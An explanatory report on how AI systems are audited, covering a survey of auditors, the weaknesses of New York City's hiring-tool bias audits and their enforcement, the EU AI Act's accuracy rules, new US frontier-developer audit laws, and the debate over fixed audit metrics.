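The survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* is still the best evidence about auditors' habits in general. The researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or closely related subjects, sent the survey to all the organisations and received 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and 46 of those said which parts of a system they assess.

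| What auditors assess | Share of 46 auditors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness | 78% |
| Quality of the training data | 78% |
| Real-world outcomes | 74% |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | 65% |
| Security, privacy and consent | 59% |
| The company's working environment and engineering process | 52% |
| Systems for reporting harm or appealing decisions | 52% |

When asked about specific methods, over 70% of the auditors said they measured accuracy separately for different groups of people. Fewer than 40% said they tested robustness to adversarial use, which was one of the four least common methods, along with examining whistleblower protection. Many of the audits therefore probably did not include a deliberate attack on the system.

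7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% used no ready-made AI auditing software. Two auditors who both reported measuring fairness may therefore have calculated different things. Outsiders could rarely check. When 43 auditors were asked for a link to their methods, only seven provided any documentation and only four linked to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing these.

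What auditors can measure also depends on their relationship to the company. No first-party auditors lacked necessary data or technical access, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. Having access did not mean that companies followed auditors' advice, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make.

These percentages are all rough. If the 46 auditors were a random sample, the 95% interval around 78% would run from 64% to 88%. But they chose to respond, they described their own work, and most were American. The researchers also concentrated on professional auditors, so they may have missed people who test systems on behalf of affected communities. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how common attacks have become now that red teaming is the main way to test language models.

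Later researchers have mostly read audits and tests instead of questioning the people who carry them out. Examples include Davis, Martin and Moon's review of work on whole-system audits and the review of 445 language model benchmarks. Researchers can now also study more than a hundred audits published under a New York City law, all of which were supposed to follow the same rules.

### New York's hiring-tool law

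New York's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. After two postponements, the rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the rule page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The rules cover software that scores, ranks or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

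Auditors must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, sets these calculations as a minimum, so auditors may report more.

The law doesn't require auditors to measure whether the tool picks good candidates. If a tool chose people at random, its impact ratios would all be close to 1 in a large enough sample, and its audit would look excellent. The required figures would not show that candidates with the right skills had no better chance than anyone else.

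The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The city was relying on publicity, hoping that candidates would avoid biased employers and that employers would buy fairer tools.

For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews the 200 highest scorers and 140 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a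 ratio of 0.43.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also don't settle whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit.

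### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested compliance a few months after the law took effect. 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance": outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for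 jobs in New York. A larger sample of websites wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how many employers the law covers.

The published results were also suspiciously good. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them (2.3%) were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

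Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private. Fines for a single violation lasting all year would total at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring one. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. The researchers couldn't establish why, and they stress that their data don't prove selective publication.

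### What the published audits contain

In a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

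At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. The 2.3% in the earlier study is a share of ratios, not of audits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier reports had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports of that length will contain at least one. The two studies also covered different sets of audits, so we can't tell from them whether the tools became more or less biased.

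Many of the ratios depended on candidates whose sex or race nobody had recorded. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and several audits had more candidates with missing information than without it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

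*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

For example, suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 known applicants from one group and 50% of those from the most selected group, for an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants have no recorded group, the first group's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.6 to 1.27. With bounds of this kind, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. This figure assumes the extreme case, in which all applicants with no recorded group belong to whichever group is being checked. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

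Some audits used no real candidates. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores produce good impact ratios whatever the tool does, so the audit did not test the tool.

An employer can also rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same software. Suppose a tool selects 50 of one employer's 100 male applicants and 30 of its 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.6. At the other employers in the pool, it selects half of the 900 men and half of the 900 women. The first employer can then post the pooled ratio of 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that had posted it. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington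 seemed to share some of the same results.

The group with the highest selection rate is supposed to be the reference, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. This was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is reasonable because small samples are noisy, but it mostly removed Indigenous applicants from the results.

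Audit vendors have noticed problems too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software at the auditing firm Eticas to produce the required figures. They say other cities should address several difficulties before copying the law, including data quality, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself.

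### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

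The department also depended on complaints, and few people complained. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance because so few complaints reached it, just as a low appeal rate doesn't show that an agency's decisions are correct.

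In the comptroller's comparison, staff counted potential violations, some of which may not be actual violations. All 32 companies reviewed had published an audit, so the review couldn't measure how many employers had unlawfully failed to publish one.

The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the comptroller had listed. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

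The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner in early 2026 after working at the Federal Trade Commission, has more money and staff and is taking a more aggressive approach. This may affect employers that use hiring tools, but the department will find unpublished audits only if it looks for them.

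### Accuracy and robustness in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers much of what New York's law leaves out. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for choosing job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Developers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their use. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Developers must also protect the systems against faults and attackers who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model.

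Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so an auditor can use it to check whether the developer has declared an accuracy figure, but not whether the figure is high enough. The developer of the benefits agency's fraud detector could declare that it is 95% accurate and leave out that 85% of its flags are wrong. A regulator could object because the article refers to "relevant" accuracy metrics, but the regulator would have to argue that positive predictive value is relevant.

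Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, the law presumes that a developer who follows it has met the requirements it covers. Both bodies missed their original 2025 deadline.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards weren't ready. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. Under that agreement, Article 15 will apply to uses such as hiring and public benefits from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products with their own safety laws from 2 August 2028.

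In many cases no outsider will check the result, because the Act requires an outside "notified body" to examine the documents only for some applications (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*). The developer of a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own compliance, so the assessment is a first-party audit.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. These companies must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Terzis and colleagues note that neither this law nor Britain's Online Safety Act specifies a method for assessing algorithms. One platform could therefore measure how often its recommendations lead to illegal posts while another interviews users, and readers could not compare the results.

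### Audits of frontier developers

In 2026, American lawmakers began to require audits of the companies that build the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition's staff advised lawmakers on several of the bills.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. Developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which covers cybersecurity and internal governance. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework. But if the developer commits only to testing for jailbreaks and sets no maximum success rate, it could keep that commitment and still release a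 model that is easy to jailbreak.

California started by regulating the auditors. One law, SB 813, requires a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for them. Another, AB 1405, creates a public register and bans anyone who isn't on it from selling or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Licensing may keep out unqualified auditors, but it doesn't determine what auditors must measure.

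The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

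The companies have a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing the audits. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has published the criteria. If the audits cover only those controls, they will resemble security attestations and won't measure how often the models fail. These will be second-party audits because the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

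Brundage and colleagues had published a more detailed plan in January 2026. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They also recommend that the companies with the most advanced models soon reach the second level, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation more broadly.

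An assurance level describes the evidence behind a conclusion, not how well the system performs. An auditor could establish at the second level that a model's safeguards are poor, or at the first level that they appear excellent, so a buyer needs to know both the finding and the level. Brundage and colleagues don't prescribe particular metrics, but they want auditors to choose the measures and criteria themselves instead of confirming the ones a company has selected.

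| Rule or proposal | What it tells an auditor to measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios | In force since July 2023 |
| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with no fixed metrics | Due to apply from December 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a developer meets its safety duties | Enacted in 2026 |
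| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing yet; working groups will write standards | Enacted in 2026 |
| AI Assurance Levels | Four kinds of risk, with metrics chosen by the auditor | A proposal |
| White House accord | Nothing yet; standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 | Voluntary; six companies to hire auditors by 31 December |

### The dispute over fixed metrics

In the 2022 survey, 95% of respondents supported mandatory audits for at least high-stakes systems. Of the respondents, 47% wanted regulation to define exactly what an audit involves, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines without a specific definition. In a sample of 152, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

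Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing firm Parity, worried that if the law required "audits" without defining them, dishonest firms would rush to sell worthless ones. Cathy O'Neil, the head of ORCAA, another auditing firm, worried that lawmakers would define them too narrowly. Both concerns have since found some support in New York City. One auditor tested a hiring tool on random numbers and called it a bias audit, and the definition in the city's law leaves out accuracy, age and disability.

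The best argument for fixed metrics is that outsiders can compare them and regulators can enforce them. Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits from 11 auditing organisations only because every auditor had to calculate the same ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for auditors to work from public criteria clear enough to produce an unambiguous verdict. The paper, whose authors include staff of the auditing firm BABL AI, models these audits on financial audits, which give investors a conclusion they can act on.

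The US Chamber of Commerce makes a related argument about fairness to companies in its testimony on a new set of AI bills in New York City (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber wants "clear, objective, publicly available standards" before enforcement begins, because a company can't estimate the cost of obeying rules that nobody has written. It also opposes much of the package, and waiting for standards can postpone a law for years, as it has in the EU.

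The usual objection to fixed metrics is that companies will game them. *Null Compliance* cites a long line of research showing that a measurement becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions, especially for results near a threshold. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries several datasets or versions of a model and reports the one with the best ratios. This can work even when the tool is unbiased and the calculations are correct. If a group of 40 has a 13% chance of failing the four-fifths rule by luck, an auditor who reports the better of two independent samples reduces that chance to under 2%.

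New York City fixed the formula but let employers decide whether the law covered them, whose data to use and, in practice, whether to publish. Most of the trouble came from those choices, so the city's experience is weaker evidence against fixed metrics than it first appears. A law that kept the same impact ratio but required every employer using such software to submit its own counts to the city would be harder to game. The median score is the clearest case of a bad fixed metric, since an employer can calculate it correctly and still miss a large disparity among the candidates it interviews.

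Fixed metrics also go out of date. When New York passed its law in 2021, nobody was testing whether hidden instructions in an email could hijack an AI agent. A statute that listed every robustness measure known that year would have omitted one of the most important attacks on current systems. Flexible standards avoid this, and they let an auditor focus on false negatives for a tumour detector and false positives for a fraud detector. But a regulator who wants to punish a company for "inappropriate" accuracy first has to establish what accuracy was appropriate. The company will usually know more about the system and can spend more on experts.

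Supporters of auditing the organisation think both sides concentrate too much on the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the combination of software, hardware and management, and that even a rigorous test of one component can mislead. An auditor who interviews staff and reads internal records might learn that a company ignored a failed test, which no published error rate would show. Lam and colleagues also favour examining the company's procedures, because auditors who do their own testing may not judge it impartially. They would have the company run the tests and the auditor judge whether it ran them well.

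The weakness of this approach is that good procedures can still produce bad decisions. Michigan's fraud program followed its written rules, and most of its fraud findings were wrong. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, and Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier audits could become box-ticking. Terzis and colleagues expect established auditing firms to play a large part and fear that their standard routines will displace more ambitious methods. Brundage and colleagues propose a public body to oversee auditors and stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Financial auditing has had such safeguards for years, but they will take time to build for AI.

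These approaches can be combined, because a law can specify what auditors must report without setting the score a system needs. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive in a standard format, with the version of the tool and the dates of the data. Regulators could also require the number of cases with missing information and the counts behind each rate, so readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. Auditors could still add tests for new kinds of failure. These disclosures wouldn't stop a company from choosing data that makes its system look good, but they would make the choice easier to spot.

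Some goals will be hard to fit even to a standard reporting format. NTIA warned in 2023 that agreed standards might be impossible for some aspects of trustworthy AI, and it expected particular trouble with goals that involve contested moral judgements. A law can set a format for reporting a benefits agency's longest wait for an appeal, but it could hardly set one for reporting whether the agency listened to the person who appealed.
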